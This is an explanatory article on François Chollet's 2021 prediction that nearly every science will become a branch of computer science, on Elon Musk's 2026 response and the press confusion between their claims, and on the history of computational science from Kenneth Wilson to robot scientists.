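# François Chollet's 2021 forecast that nearly every science will become computer science

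## Who is François Chollet, and how did his 2021 forecast return to the news in 2026?

François Chollet (born 1989) is a French software engineer and artificial intelligence (AI) researcher who created Keras, a free software library for building neural networks. In May 2021, while working at Google, he predicted in a Twitter (now X) thread that within 10 to 20 years nearly every branch of science would be, in practice, a branch of computer science. He reshared the thread on 22 September 2026 and said the prediction was starting to look obvious. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, replied that the timeline was "conservative" and that AI would "beat all fields" by 2028 at the latest.

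Several of the news reports that followed confused Chollet's forecast about how scientists would work with Musk's comments on whether machines would outdo them.

### Chollet's career

Chollet earned an engineering degree at ENSTA Paris in 2012 and released Keras in March 2015. He joined Google soon afterwards and stayed for nine years, until November 2024.

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Writing one from scratch takes a fair amount of specialist code. With Keras, a programmer describes the network layer by layer in a few lines of Python, a language many scientists already use, and another system, such as Google's TensorFlow, does the heavy calculation. A biologist with modest programming skills can therefore try the method on her own data. Chollet also wrote a textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, which has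 sold more than 100,000 copies. Its second edition came out in 2021, the year of the thread.

Chollet had spent six years making these methods usable by people outside computer science, which gave him a good view of who was adopting them. It also gave him a stake in the idea that scientists should learn what his library and book teach, though that is not an argument against the forecast.

He has also long doubted the grander predictions about AI. His essays include *The Singularity Is Not Coming* (2012), which argues that scientific progress has been linear despite exponentially growing resources, and *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). In 2019 he published ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles for testing AI systems. Fortune (2026) summarised his core argument there as that a test of intelligence should measure how efficiently a system learns new skills, not what it already knows.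 In 2024 he and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched a $1 million prize for solving the puzzles, and after Chollet left Google the two founded an AI lab, Ndea. Some readers in 2026 took his forecast to mean that AI was about to take over science, which would be an odd prediction from someone with this record.

### Simulation, machine learning, language models and agents

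A **simulation** is a program that calculates how a system behaves from rules or equations assumed to govern it. To simulate a planet orbiting a star, for example, the program starts with the planet's position $x$ and velocity $v$, and uses Newton's law of gravity to calculate the acceleration $a(x)$ due to the star's pull. It then advances by a short interval $\Delta t$, replacing $v$ with $v + a(x)\Delta t$ and then $x$ with $x + v\Delta t$, and repeats. With one-hour steps, about 8,800 repetitions trace a year of the Earth's orbit. The programmer supplies the law, the star's mass and a starting point, and doesn't need a record of past orbits. If the law is wrong or the steps are too coarse, the answer will be wrong however fast the computer is.

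**Machine learning** (ML) means fitting a model to data so that it makes useful predictions on new cases, without hand-written rules. Suppose a chemist has measured how well 10,000 different molecules dissolve in water. She sets aside 1,000 of them and gives the rest to a training program. The program starts with arbitrary parameters, then repeatedly compares the model's predictions with the measurements and adjusts each parameter in the direction that reduces the error. Finally, she tests the model on the 1,000 molecules she set aside. The method is attractive because nobody has to write down a theory of why things dissolve. The lack of a theory is also a weakness, because the model may do badly on molecules unlike those in the data, and even its good predictions come without an explanation.

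Researchers often combine simulation and ML by running a slow simulation thousands of times, then fitting an ML model to the results. This surrogate model reproduces the simulation's output with much less computation.

A **large language model** (LLM) is an ML model that developers train on an enormous quantity of text. It first learns to predict what comes next in a passage. Further training teaches it to follow instructions and, where a computer can check the answer (as with much of mathematics and programming), to get the answer right. ChatGPT and Claude both run on LLMs. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Chollet called an LLM a "big interpolative memory". He meant that it stores patterns from its training data and fills in the gaps between them, so it struggles with a puzzle unlike anything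 in that data. Patel pressed him hard on the point, and the models have changed a great deal since.

An **AI agent** is an AI model (these days nearly always an LLM) that carries out a multi-step task by itself, using tools such as a code editor or a database. The model produces an instruction, such as to run a script on a file. Ordinary software executes the instruction and returns the result to the model as text. The model uses that result to produce the next instruction, and the loop repeats until the model produces a final answer or somebody stops it. A scientist might ask an agent to download a public dataset, remove the faulty entries, fit several models and plot the results. She would still choose the question and judge the plots, but she wouldn't have to write any code.

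Scientists did not routinely use agents of this sort in May 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, eighteen months after Chollet's thread. According to press accounts from 2026, he expected modelling and large-scale data to drive the change. Scientists already had both when he wrote the thread.

### From the thread to Musk's reply

Chollet's thread applied the forecast to fields including physics, chemistry, biology, medicine and even archaeology. He remembers many people disliking it, and his remark to that effect is the source of the 2026 reports of a hostile reception.

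He made that remark when he reshared the thread. Chum (2026) embedded the full post in *Mausk*, an article for the Polish telecoms site Telix, so its wording is not in doubt. In two sentences, Chollet wrote that the tweet had met "enormous pushback" more than five years earlier, and that "this prediction is looking obvious by the day now". The post is dated 22 September 2026. X encodes the posting time in each post's ID, which gives 17:05 UTC for this one.

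Chollet did not explain why the prediction looked obvious, and he cited no discovery, survey or field as evidence. A window of 10 to 20 years from May 2021 ends between 2031 and 2041. By September 2026, just over half of the shorter period and about a quarter of the longer one had passed, so it was a little early to call the forecast correct. The remark makes most sense as a comment on the trend.

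Musk replied overnight, and the Russian technology site iXBT carried the story at 09:41 Moscow time on 23 September, less than fourteen hours after the reshare. The Indian newspaper The Free Press Journal quoted him as calling Chollet's timeline "conservative" and writing that AI "will beat all fields by the end of next year" (2027), "or maybe 2028, at the latest".

About three weeks earlier, he had made a similar forecast in an exchange with Guillermo Rauch, the chief executive of the web company Vercel. He said AI would do any purely digital task better than people by the end of 2027. The Free Press Journal reported that he distinguished such tasks from physical work, which he described as "shaping atoms". His reply to Chollet, at least as quoted, does not make that distinction, although plenty of science involves physical work.

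The dates in Musk's forecasts have also shifted. According to the newspaper's account of the exchange with Chollet, Musk expected in 2017 that AI would outperform people at everything between about 2030 and 2040. In 2024 he expected it to be smarter than any individual human by the end of 2025. That date had passed when he spoke at Davos in January 2026, where he predicted much the same thing by the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. These forecasts do not all describe the same milestone, so they cannot all be compared directly.

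Two months after the exchange, on 22 November 2026, Musk went further and declared that superintelligence had arrived. Two days earlier, the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge had announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis together with Claude. Yann LeCun, another prominent AI researcher, objected that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, according to El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI*.

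### What the press made of it

Chollet's forecast changed as reporters passed it on, and a good deal of the change happened in single words.

iXBT's report is by a writer who signs as Jin. Jin (2026), in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (roughly, "AI will surpass people in all fields by the end of 2027"), summarised the 2021 thread correctly: nearly every scientific discipline would in effect become a branch of computer science. But the opening sentence has Musk "confirming" that forecast. He did nothing of the kind. One can believe that every archaeologist will soon depend on computing and also that no machine will match a good archaeologist for decades. It is possible to hold the reverse as well, that machines will overtake archaeologists whose own daily work has hardly changed. Agreement with one forecast does not commit anybody to the other.

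Chum's article has the same trouble in a stronger form. Its second paragraph gives the thread's content accurately, down to the five fields. By the last paragraph, the 10 to 20 years have become the time needed for the "full dominance" of AI in science, which Musk had now cut to little more than a year. On that telling the two men disagree only about the date. (The headline also misspells Musk's name, which does not suggest a long edit.)

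Some of the distortion came from translation. Musk's phrase "beat all fields" is odd English, and he did not spell out whether AI would beat the average practitioner, the best one, or the whole profession combined. Jin and Chum both translated it as AI surpassing *people* in all fields, which is probably what he meant but is much clearer than the original. The two articles also name the same five fields in the same order, followed by the same two driving forces. Jin credits Musk's post and the Indian news site Firstpost, and Chum's version seems likely to come from the same English text. If so, the two reports are not independent evidence of what the thread contained.

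Two stories involving Musk broke on the same day, and reporters put them in the same article. One was about Chollet's forecast, and the other was about Musk's own, unrelated prediction about robots. Right after quoting Musk, Jin added that "he" had also predicted at least a billion humanoid robots within ten years. Because the article was about Chollet's forecast, a reader could easily take "he" to mean Chollet. The sentence links to another iXBT article from the same day, *Миллиард роботов в течение 10 лет, 100 миллиардов — через 20 лет* (2026) ("A billion robots within 10 years, 100 billion in 20"), which clearly attributes the prediction to Musk, in an interview with the Chinese broadcaster CCTV Finance. Chum also attributed it to Musk, though the Telix page places the robot quotation directly above Chollet's post.

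The Free Press Journal was more careful. Its article, which draws on a report in India Today, distinguishes between AI becoming indispensable in a field and AI outperforming the field's best human experts. It treats Chollet's prediction as being about technology becoming embedded in research, and Musk's as a much stronger claim. The article makes a small error in saying the reshare came "nearly five years" after the thread, when the gap was five years and four months.

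The newspaper also makes a subtler mistake. It mostly describes the change already under way as *AI* becoming an essential tool, and it counts running simulations among the things AI does, but most simulation involves no AI. The planet program above has no learned parameters or training data, and astronomers were doing calculations of that kind long before Keras existed. A physicist who spends her week on such programs is an example of what Chollet predicted, even if she never uses a language model.

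## What exactly did Chollet claim?

Chollet's opening post applies the forecast to "nearly every branch" of science, from physics to archaeology. He expected realistic simulations, big data analysis and machine learning to bring the change about. In their two articles about AI, Jin and Chum mentioned only modelling and large-scale data, leaving out machine learning, the only one of the three that most people would call AI.

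Physicists, chemists and biologists already had computational specialties in 2021, so the forecast adds something only if it means that such work will become the ordinary way of doing each science. That includes archaeology, which looks like the hard case because people associate it with excavation.

Chollet supported the forecast by comparing science to business. He said that most companies had become "tech companies" between 2000 and 2020, including the retailer Walmart, the insurer AXA and the delivery company FedEx. In a later post he asked readers to take the forecast "seriously, but not literally". He also wrote that scientists would "soon" need CS proficiency, his term for computing skill that includes machine learning, to stay relevant.

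### Reclassification, dependence and skill

Chollet meant his opening post "seriously, but not literally". Read literally, it predicts that nearly every science will become part of the study of computation: what a computer can calculate, how quickly, and how to design programs that do it. But a chemist who wants to know why a catalyst stops working is asking a question about chemistry, even if she spends all day at a screen. The obvious objection to the thread, that physics and biology have their own subject matter, therefore applies only to the literal reading, which Chollet ruled out.

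That leaves two claims that are easy to confuse. The **dependence claim** is that most of what scientists do will require computing. The **skill claim** is that scientists without CS proficiency will not stay relevant. A field can fit one claim without fitting the other. For example, an MRI scanner records radio signals that a program has to turn into a picture. Radiologists could not work without that program, but very few of them could write it.

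Even if a science depends on computing, its scientists need computing skills only if nobody else can do the computing for them well enough or cheaply enough. The natural reply to the skill claim is that scientists could hire someone to do it, which does not weaken the dependence claim.

Chollet's advice that scientists learn to program is easier to justify than either claim. A biology student with forty years of work ahead of her can learn in several months, and that time is probably well spent if there is even a modest chance that her field will demand the skill. An archaeologist five years from retirement could sensibly ignore the advice even while accepting the whole forecast.

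The wording is vague in important places. "Nearly every" allows an unspecified number of exceptions. Losing relevance might mean losing one's job, struggling to publish, or no longer working at the front of the field. It would be easy to check whether someone had lost their job, but very hard to check whether they were still at the front of their field. If a critic points to a successful archaeologist who can't program, a defender of the forecast could say that she is an exception or that she isn't really at the front of her field.

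### What he left out

The term "AI" does not appear in the thread. Machine learning does, but only as one of three drivers.

Chollet also did not predict that machines would do research better than scientists. He seems to have assumed that they wouldn't, at least during the careers of the people he was addressing. He would have had little reason to tell a young chemist to learn programming if he expected machines to be better chemists by the time she had a permanent job.

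He also did not claim that discovery would speed up. A science can become thoroughly computational and still produce results at the same rate as before, perhaps because the remaining problems are harder. That would fit the argument of his 2012 essay, since computing power is one of the resources that had grown without speeding up science.

Finally, Chollet did not say that experiments would end. Two of his three drivers depend on data that somebody has to collect. The chemist has 10,000 solubility measurements because people dissolved things and recorded what happened. Simulations also need measurements, to set their starting values and to check the assumed equations. A more computational science could easily need more laboratory work.

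### 2031, 2041 or "soon"

Chollet told scientists that they would need CS proficiency "soon", but his forecast was for 10 to 20 years later, starting in 2031, which few people would call soon, especially in software.

Some of the tension disappears because the window marks when nearly every branch will have changed, so the slowest fields determine it. A physicist would need computing skill well before an archaeologist did. People also have to learn a skill before their field depends on it. A student who began a doctorate in 2021 would finish around 2026 and might be in mid-career in 2041, so "soon" was reasonable advice for that student even on the slower schedule.

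The rest of the tension is harder to resolve, because Chollet also expected part of the skill to become unnecessary. He gave a talk, *The Next Five Years of Keras & Tensor Flow with Francois Chollet* (2021), in the week of Keras's sixth birthday, which puts it in March, about two months before the thread. Scale, an AI data company, posted it that June. The talk was about deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. Chollet called deep learning's full realisation a "multi decade transformation" and expected it to become as commonplace as web development. He guessed that people were using it for perhaps 10% to 15% of the problems it could solve, and he expected them to tackle the rest over the next 5 to 10 years.

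He then described a tool he could imagine within the same 5 to 10 years. The user would supply a dataset, a metric to optimise and some expert knowledge about the problem. The software would search for a suitable model design, tune its settings and return a model ready for use. It would also warn the user if the data were insufficient or the goal badly specified. He thought humans should not be adjusting settings by trial and error. He said his team was not ready to build the whole system but was working on its foundations. These included Keras Tuner, which searches for good settings automatically, and AutoKeras, which produces a trained model from a dataset.

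Chollet expected the automatic tool to arrive between 2026 and 2031, and the forecast window opens in 2031. If he was right about both, the skill of designing and training models would be most valuable during the 2020s, and software would have taken over much of it before nearly every science had become computational. "Soon" would then be good advice, but the claim about the skill would be much less certain as a statement about 2041.

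Chollet said data scientists would still have work to do, concentrating on specifying the problem and curating the data. Both take skill, but for a working scientist much of that skill is domain expertise. A chemist who recognizes that a batch of measurements came from a badly calibrated instrument, for example, is using knowledge of chemistry or its instruments, not computer science.

His comparison with web development can also be used both for and against his forecast. Most research groups have a web page, but few of their members could build one from scratch.

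### Did most companies become tech companies?

The Free Press Journal took Chollet's business comparison to mean that firms such as Walmart and FedEx came to rely heavily on software while remaining retail and logistics companies. That is probably what he meant, though the observation wasn't new in 2021.

Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had made the same point about companies ten years earlier in a Wall Street Journal essay. Andreessen (2011), in *Why Software Is Eating the World*, used two of the same three companies as examples. He wrote that Walmart had used software to run its logistics and crush its competitors, and that FedEx was "a software network that happens to have trucks". He also roughly covered AXA's industry, describing finance as a business in which software carries out practically every transaction.

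But Andreessen predicted more than reliance on software. He expected software to disrupt many more industries over the following ten years, with new Silicon Valley companies doing the disrupting more often than not. He made an exception for industries with a large physical component, such as oil and gas, where he thought software was mainly an opportunity for established firms. Walmart, FedEx and AXA are established firms that took up software. If science follows their example, chemists will take up computing themselves rather than lose their field to computer scientists.

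The ten years covered by Andreessen's prediction ended in August 2021, three months after the thread. The journalist Timothy B. Lee reviewed the prediction in *Why I'm not worried about AI causing mass unemployment* (2023). He concluded that computers and smartphones had become ubiquitous but that health care, education, housing and transport had changed only modestly. People largely go to the same schools and hospitals as they did 10 or 20 years ago, he wrote. Lee also grouped the successful internet start-ups founded since 2009. The social networks and messaging apps had mostly entered markets that other technology companies already dominated, and the payment companies had put better interfaces on existing financial services. Among the companies that used software to sell something physical, Airbnb and Uber had lasted, but the scooter company Bird had lost 97% of its value and the office-rental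 company WeWork had failed to upend commercial property.

Lee's article is a strong objection to Andreessen but a much weaker one to Chollet, because the claim that sciences will come to depend on computing requires only that computing be ubiquitous. The article does suggest that a science might come to depend completely on computing and still look rather familiar to someone who left it in 2000.

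Whether Walmart counts as a tech company depends on the test. Ben Thompson, a business analyst, proposed one in 2019, while investors were arguing about WeWork. MIT Sloan Management Review's *What It Means To Be a Tech Company* describes his test as "the centrality of software". In Stratechery's *Business Models* collection, Thompson says the test is how much software, with its unusual characteristics, affects the company's core business. The main characteristic is that an extra copy of a program costs almost nothing. WeWork's share prospectus used the word "technology" more than 100 times, but the company failed the test because it spent a huge part of its revenue on rent. Chollet's three examples don't do much better, since Walmart has to buy each tin of soup it sells, FedEx has to move each parcel, and AXA has to pay claims.

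In 2026, people in the retail trade were still arguing about whether Walmart was a technology company, a question Chollet considered settled by 2020. Modern Retail's *Walmart is basically a tech company now* (2026) cited a stock market value above $1 trillion, a move to the technology-heavy Nasdaq exchange, and growth of 27% in online sales and 33% in US advertising. Fortune (2026) described Walmart's investment of billions of dollars in connecting its 4,600 US stores to its online business. On the trade site RetailWire, Carol Spieckerman called Walmart a technology company that sells products, while Craig Sundstrom and Neil Saunders both called the idea "silly". Saunders noted that about 58% of Amazon's revenue comes from outside retail, against well under 5% of Walmart's. In announcing its annual report, Walmart (2026) described itself as "people-led, tech-powered" and thanked its 2.1 million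 staff.

Benedict Evans, a technology analyst, had offered a way out of this argument in March 2021, two months before Chollet's thread. His essay *Outgrowing software* points out that Walmart used trucks and motorways (and computers) to change retail, but nobody calls it a trucking company. Once every firm is a software company, he argued, that description is no longer very informative, and the important questions are about other things, such as what an online shop should sell and how customers will hear of it. Spotify runs on software, but why musicians earn so little from streaming is a question for the record labels.

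Evans's argument applies easily to science. If every archaeologist uses computers for nearly everything, calling archaeology a branch of computer science will be about as useful as calling Walmart a trucking company. Chollet could accept this and keep his forecast, since he had already asked people not to take him literally.

### What happened to the jobs

Other data show how computing changed people's work during Chollet's 20 years. In *Digitalization and the American workforce*, a Brookings Institution report, Muro, Liu and colleagues (2017) gave 545 US occupations a digital score. They used two measures from O\*NET, a government-funded database built on surveys of people in each occupation: how much knowledge of computers and electronics a job requires, and how central working with a computer is to it. They put both on a common scale up to 100 and weighted them equally. A job with a level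 of 5 out of 7 (about 71 on the common scale) and an importance of 3 on a scale from 1 to 5 (50 on the common scale) scores about 60, which is where their "high" category begins. Jobs below 33 count as "low".

Between 2002 and 2016, the share of US workers in high-scoring occupations rose from 4.8% to 23%, while the share in low-scoring ones fell from 55.7% to 29.5%. The average score across occupations rose from 29 to 46, and scores increased in 517 of the 545 occupations. Most of the shift came from existing jobs becoming more digital, and a smaller part came from growth in occupations that were already digital.

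Chollet was right that ordinary work changed a lot, but it changed unevenly. The first five rows below are the kinds of jobs found in retail, delivery and insurance, and the next five are the closest matches to his five sciences. The last two are for comparison.

| Occupation | Score, 2002 | Score, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Cashiers | 35 | 36 |
| Stock clerks and order fillers | 21 | 36 |
| Retail salespersons | 35 | 46 |
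| Light truck and delivery drivers | 5 | 27 |
| Insurance underwriters | 28 | 53 |
| Medical scientists | 44 | 62 |
| Anthropologists and archaeologists | 29 | 64 |
| Chemists | 49 | 66 |
| Biochemists and biophysicists | 29 | 68 |
| University physics teachers | 41 | 77 |
| Travel agents | 57 | 64 |
| Application software developers | 97 | 94 |

Cashiers' scores barely changed over the 14 years in which their employers supposedly became tech companies. All five groups of scientists had reached the high category by 2016, five years before the thread. Archaeologists more than doubled their score, so archaeology seems a less difficult case for Chollet's forecast. By these scores, the scientists were well ahead of the workforces he used as a model for them.

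The score rises with computer use and general knowledge of computers, so using a booking system or a spreadsheet counts towards it. Travel agents scored 64, the same as archaeologists, though nobody supposes that travel agents write programs. Radio and television announcers scored 73, higher than chemists. The scores are therefore decent evidence for the dependence claim but almost none for the skill claim.

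The industry averages are even less useful for deciding what counts as a tech company. Retail rose from 28 to 41, transport and warehousing from 15 to 33, and finance and insurance from 39 to 55. No industry reached 60. The information and communications technology industry averaged only 44, so by this measure AXA's industry, finance and insurance, was more digital than the technology industry. Muro and colleagues also gave each occupation a single national score, whether the person worked for Walmart or a corner shop, and some of the surveys behind the 2016 figures dated from as early as 2009.

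Newer European figures separate the people who make software systems from the people who use them. The Brussels Times' *ICT workforce hits 10 million in EU, growth slows sharply in 2025* reports data from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. In 2025, 10.45 million people worked as information and communication technology (ICT) specialists. They made up 5.0% of everyone in work, up 1.5 percentage points from 2015. Sweden had the highest share, at only 8.9%. Eurostat's definition, which EU Reporter reproduces, covers people who can develop, operate and maintain ICT systems and who mainly do this in their job.

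Business software is far more common than that. In 2025, 89% of large EU firms and 41% of small ones used enterprise resource planning systems, which track a company's orders, stock and accounts, according to The Brussels Times' *Large firms dominate EU e-business adoption, leaving small ones far behind*. So nearly all of Europe's large companies depend on software, while about one worker in twenty has the job of making or running it. The definition leaves out an accountant who writes the occasional script, so the share of people with some programming skill must be higher, but it would have to be much higher to support the skill claim.

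### Buying the skill instead of learning it

A company can depend on software without its staff learning to write any, because it can pay somebody else to do it. In a survey by Spain's national statistics institute, INE, outside providers maintained the ICT infrastructure in 60% of firms, and the firm's own employees did so in 27%. Employees did this work in 63% of firms with 250 or more staff, but in only 23% of those with 10 to 49.

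Large companies that write their own software give the job to specialists. Retail TouchPoints' *Walmart to Lay Off or Relocate 1,000 Corporate Jobs* (2026) describes a reorganisation of the divisions that write Walmart's software. Separate teams had been solving the same problems for the US stores, the Sam's Club warehouses and the foreign markets, and the company wanted them to build one shared platform. A manager who orders stock through that platform depends on it every day but has little reason to learn how to program it.

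Chollet's comparison of sciences with companies doesn't support the skill claim, which is about individual people. A company can become a tech company, in any sense of the term, by adding a division. A science could likewise become computational by adding specialists, while most of its practitioners went on as before. A laboratory can buy an instrument that comes with its own analysis software, pay a central university service, or bring in a statistician as co-author. A laboratory with a dozen members resembles the small Spanish firms more than the large ones.

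There are decent replies on Chollet's behalf. Companies can buy accounting software because thousands of them need to do the same accounts, but a scientist with a new question may need an analysis that nobody has done before and no product provides. Scientists who write their own code can also try ideas faster. In his March talk, Chollet described progress in deep learning as a loop from idea to experiment to results to the next idea. He said the winner of a data science competition is the person who goes round the loop most often, not the one with the best ideas. A biologist who waits a week for a programmer each time she wants to try something will go round it about fifty times a year, while a rival who writes her own code might do that many in two weeks.

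Andreessen's essay also describes how the bookseller Borders handed its online business to Amazon in 2001 because it thought online book sales were not strategically important. Ten years later, Borders was collapsing and Amazon was the largest bookseller in the world. Borders had outsourced what turned out to be the core of its business. A laboratory doesn't run this risk by paying someone else to manage its email, but it might by outsourcing all its data analysis, if its discoveries come from that analysis.

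The number of scientists in that position will differ between fields and has probably changed since 2021. Using an AI agent is another way to get the skill from outside, and it cuts the wait from a week to minutes, which weakens the argument from speed. The scientist still has to notice when the analysis is wrong, and it is unclear how much programming she needs to know to do that.

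## Was the idea new in 2021?

Hardly any of Chollet's idea was new. Scientists had been predicting for about forty years that computing would change every field, and in 2006 a group of them wrote that by 2020 nobody would be able to do science without computational skill. Chollet gave a different date, mentioned archaeology, and stated the point more bluntly.

Other researchers had spent even longer trying to build programs that make discoveries on their own, but that work was a precursor to Musk's forecast, not Chollet's.

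### Kenneth Wilson's third way of doing science

Kenneth Wilson, a physicist at Cornell University, won the 1982 Nobel Prize for his work on the renormalization group, a procedure for problems in which many parts interact at many scales. One example is a magnet near the temperature at which it loses its magnetism. The historian Julia Menzel told William Thomas (2025), in *Q&A*, that Wilson often said he devised the procedure while trying to imagine how to program a computer to solve physics problems.

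In December 1982 a panel of fifteen scientists and engineers, chaired by the mathematician Peter Lax, urged the US government to pay for more supercomputers and to train people to use them. *Report of the Panel on Large Scale Computing in Science and Engineering* (Lax 1982) includes a paper by Wilson, who was on the panel. Wilson wrote that scientists had mostly used computers to collect and analyse data, but that university theorists were now turning to simulation in a great many fields. He wanted universities to train "all science majors" in large-scale computing, because graduates would need it to compete for jobs. Chollet made almost the same claim about skills 38 years later. Wilson also complained that most American scientists were "both ignorant and highly skeptical" of large-scale simulation.

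In *Needed: more computers in universities*, Wilson (1983) made the scientific argument that theorists were running out of problems they could solve on paper. He pointed out that the hydrogen atom has an exact solution, but the chemical bond, turbulence and the life history of a star do not. He thought university computing capacity for basic research could grow more than ten-million-fold within a decade.

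In a talk at Fermilab, the American particle physics laboratory, Wilson used weather forecasting to show why people would want so much computing power. NASA can track a spacecraft precisely with a reasonably powerful computer. To forecast the weather over a region 10,000 miles square, a program might divide the air into cells 100 miles across, stacked in 100 layers. That gives $100 \times 100 \times 100$, or a million, cells, each requiring about as much computation as one spacecraft. By Wilson's reckoning, computers had become roughly a million times more capable since 1950, which was just enough for this forecast. But the cells are very coarse, and halving their size in every direction multiplies their number by eight.

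Gordon Bell, a computer designer then at the US National Science Foundation, stated the idea most broadly in *The Future of Scientific Computing* (1987). He credited Wilson with the view that computational science was now the "third paradigm of science", supplementing theory and experiment. Bell added that "every field of science is changing", listing chemistry, biology, materials and astrophysics. He also put the number of supercomputer users at about 6,000, so the change can't yet have reached most scientists in those fields. In *Massive Parallelism in the Future of Science* (1988), the computer scientist Peter Denning gave scientists a decade to become "masters" of the new methods.

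On Wilson's usual account, computing was a third way of doing science alongside theory and experiment, so an experimenter could carry on experimenting while colleagues ran simulations. The main difference is that Chollet expected the experimenter to need computing as well.

Wilson, though, sometimes went further than Chollet. Menzel told Thomas that Wilson imagined a future in which scientists might do all experiments on a supercomputer instead of in a laboratory. The physicist Philip Anderson replied that there were "lies, damned lies, and supercomputing". He doubted that simulation could ever adequately replace an experiment. This is a good objection to Wilson's vision, but it doesn't apply to Chollet, who never said that experiments would end.

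Wilson also had a stake in his forecast, as Chollet did with Keras. He was trying to persuade industry and the Reagan administration to pay for supercomputing centres, at a time when US government funding for physics had, according to Menzel, fallen by about half in less than a decade. They agreed to pay, and one of the centres went to Cornell.

Wilson met plenty of resistance from colleagues. In the Fermilab talk, he warned companies not to hire a Nobel laureate as a computing consultant, because the subject would bore most laureates. He plausibly traced this attitude to the 1960s, when a single mainframe typically served a whole university and one researcher could get only a few seconds of its time. Professors remembered watching their graduate students struggle with the machine for a long time and accomplish nothing. Wilson concluded that universities would have to retrain the faculty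 as well as the students.

### A deadline of 2020

In July 2005 Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge organised a workshop in Venice, where more than 30 scientists discussed the future of their fields. Microsoft published their conclusions in 2006 as *Towards 2020 Science*, which comes closer to Chollet's thread than anything Wilson wrote.

The group discussed all three of Chollet's drivers. It expected simulation to spread as computers improved. It also described rapid growth in data. The Sanger Centre, a British genetics institute, already held 150 terabytes of genomic data, and its collection of DNA sequences was doubling every year. One chapter describes a shift from forming a hypothesis, running an experiment and analysing the results to forming a hypothesis and looking up the answer in a database. Another covers machine learning, which the group recommended for the many problems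 too complex to simulate from first principles.

The group rejected Wilson's view of computation as a separate pillar of science beside theory and experiment. It called that arrangement "an intermediate, unsustainable and undesirable state", and wanted computing to become part of how every scientist works. Chollet predicted a similar merging of computing and the sciences.

But the group also wanted other sciences to adopt the concepts of computer science, which Chollet did not ask for. Its chairman, Stephen Emmott, distinguished *computing*, which had been helping scientists for fifty years, from *computer science*, whose concepts he expected to change the content of the other sciences. The report's worked example from biology is the MAPK cascade, a chain of proteins that passes signals inside a cell. One of the group's contributors modelled it in the pi-calculus, a notation that computer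 scientists use to describe programs exchanging messages. Each protein becomes a small process with a few possible states, and each reaction becomes a message between two processes. A biologist can then build a model of a large system out of models of its parts, as a programmer would, and reason about it mathematically.

If most of biology went this way, people might call it a branch of computer science and mean it almost literally. The group predicted that computer science would become as fundamental to biology as mathematics is to physics. Chollet asked readers not to take him literally, and his forecast required only that the tools spread.

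Emmott saw an ally in Stephen Wolfram, the physicist who wrote *A New Kind of Science*. Wolfram's book is largely about cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules. Emmott was careful to distinguish his own "new kinds" of science from Wolfram's, but he agreed with what he took to be Wolfram's larger claim, that general rules that a machine can execute will transform science. That claim is about the form scientific theories will take, whereas a science could fully meet Chollet's forecast without changing its theories.

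In its seventh finding, the group predicted that by 2020 nobody would be able to do science without being fully literate in both computing and mathematics, although it insisted that it was not trying to forecast anything.

Whether that came true depends on what literacy means. If it means being able to work with data and software, the group was probably right about most fields, though that was fairly easy to predict in 2006. If it means the kind of skill Chollet had in mind, the best evidence against the group is his own thread. Five months after 2020 ended, he told scientists that they would need CS proficiency *soon*, so even an advocate of the idea evidently thought it hadn't happened by the deadline.

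The claim about dependence was much better supported. *From Data to Knowledge to Discoveries* (2008), published in the journal *Scientific Programming*, describes computational experimentation as already "ubiquitous" across the sciences. It defines the term broadly, including data analysis and simulation as well as generating and testing hypotheses. By that definition, the dependence Chollet predicted in 2021 already existed in 2008.

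The term "computational thinking" also goes back to Wilson's time. Denning, who counted Wilson among his mentors, recalls that early computational scientists used it for the way they investigated nature with models and supercomputer simulations. The 2006 group used the same term for the computational skill it wanted to bring into the rest of science.

### Programs meant to make the discoveries

Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel Prize-winning biologist, taught himself to program, which makes him a good example of the scientist Chollet wanted. But his use of the skill belongs to a different history, that of automating science. In the 1960s he and colleagues at Stanford set out to automate part of chemistry for a Mars lander, which would need to do some of the science by itself because it would be too far away for scientists to direct every step. According to *The Future of Fundamental Science Led by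 Generative Closed-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Zenil, Tegnér and colleagues, 2023), the team worked on automating mass spectrometry, in which an instrument breaks up a substance and measures the masses of the fragments. Chemists then work out the original molecule from the fragments. The programs, Dendral and its successor Meta-Dendral, were influential in AI, but the computers of the day were not capable enough for the mission, as the OECD's *A framework for evaluating the AI-driven automation of science* recounts.

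In the 1970s Herbert Simon, who won a Nobel Prize and the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, led work on Bacon, a program that looked for laws in tables of numbers. Its best-known success was rediscovering Kepler's third law of planetary motion. The method can be followed by hand. If $D$ is a planet's distance from the Sun and $P$ is the time it takes to orbit, both measured relative to the Earth's, then Jupiter has $D = 5.20$ and $P = 11.86$, and Saturn has $D = 9.54$ and $P = 29.46$.

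1. $D$ and $P$ rise together, so the program tries their ratio, $D/P$. This comes to 1 for the Earth, 0.44 for Jupiter and 0.32 for Saturn.
2. $D/P$ falls as $D$ rises, so it tries their product, $D^2/P$, and gets 1, 2.28 and 3.09.
3. $D^2/P$ rises as $D/P$ falls, so it multiplies those two and gets $D^3/P^2$, which is 1.00 for all three planets. That is Kepler's law.

The objection to Bacon was that somebody had cleaned up the data first. Kepler had to decide which quantities mattered and work out the distances from observations of where the planets appeared in the sky, and that was arguably most of the discovery. The same objection applies to many later claims for discovery programs, because people had already solved part of the problem before running the program.

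Ross King, a pioneer of the robot scientist, set out to automate the rest of the scientific process. A robot scientist starts with background knowledge in a form that a program can reason about. The program generates hypotheses and picks an experiment that will distinguish between them efficiently, and a laboratory robot carries it out. The program then updates the probability of each hypothesis based on the result, and repeats the cycle until one hypothesis survives or the supplies run out. The OECD essay rates such machines level four on an automation scale of zero to five, because people still have to provide the starting information and the consumables. A level five system would be at least as good as a human scientist and need no human involvement.

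In 2020 the Alan Turing Institute in London held a workshop on building an AI system capable of Nobel-quality research. Participants expected level-five systems to be widespread in 20 to 30 years. The physicist Frank Wilczek had been more cautious, predicting that in 100 years the best physicist would be a machine.

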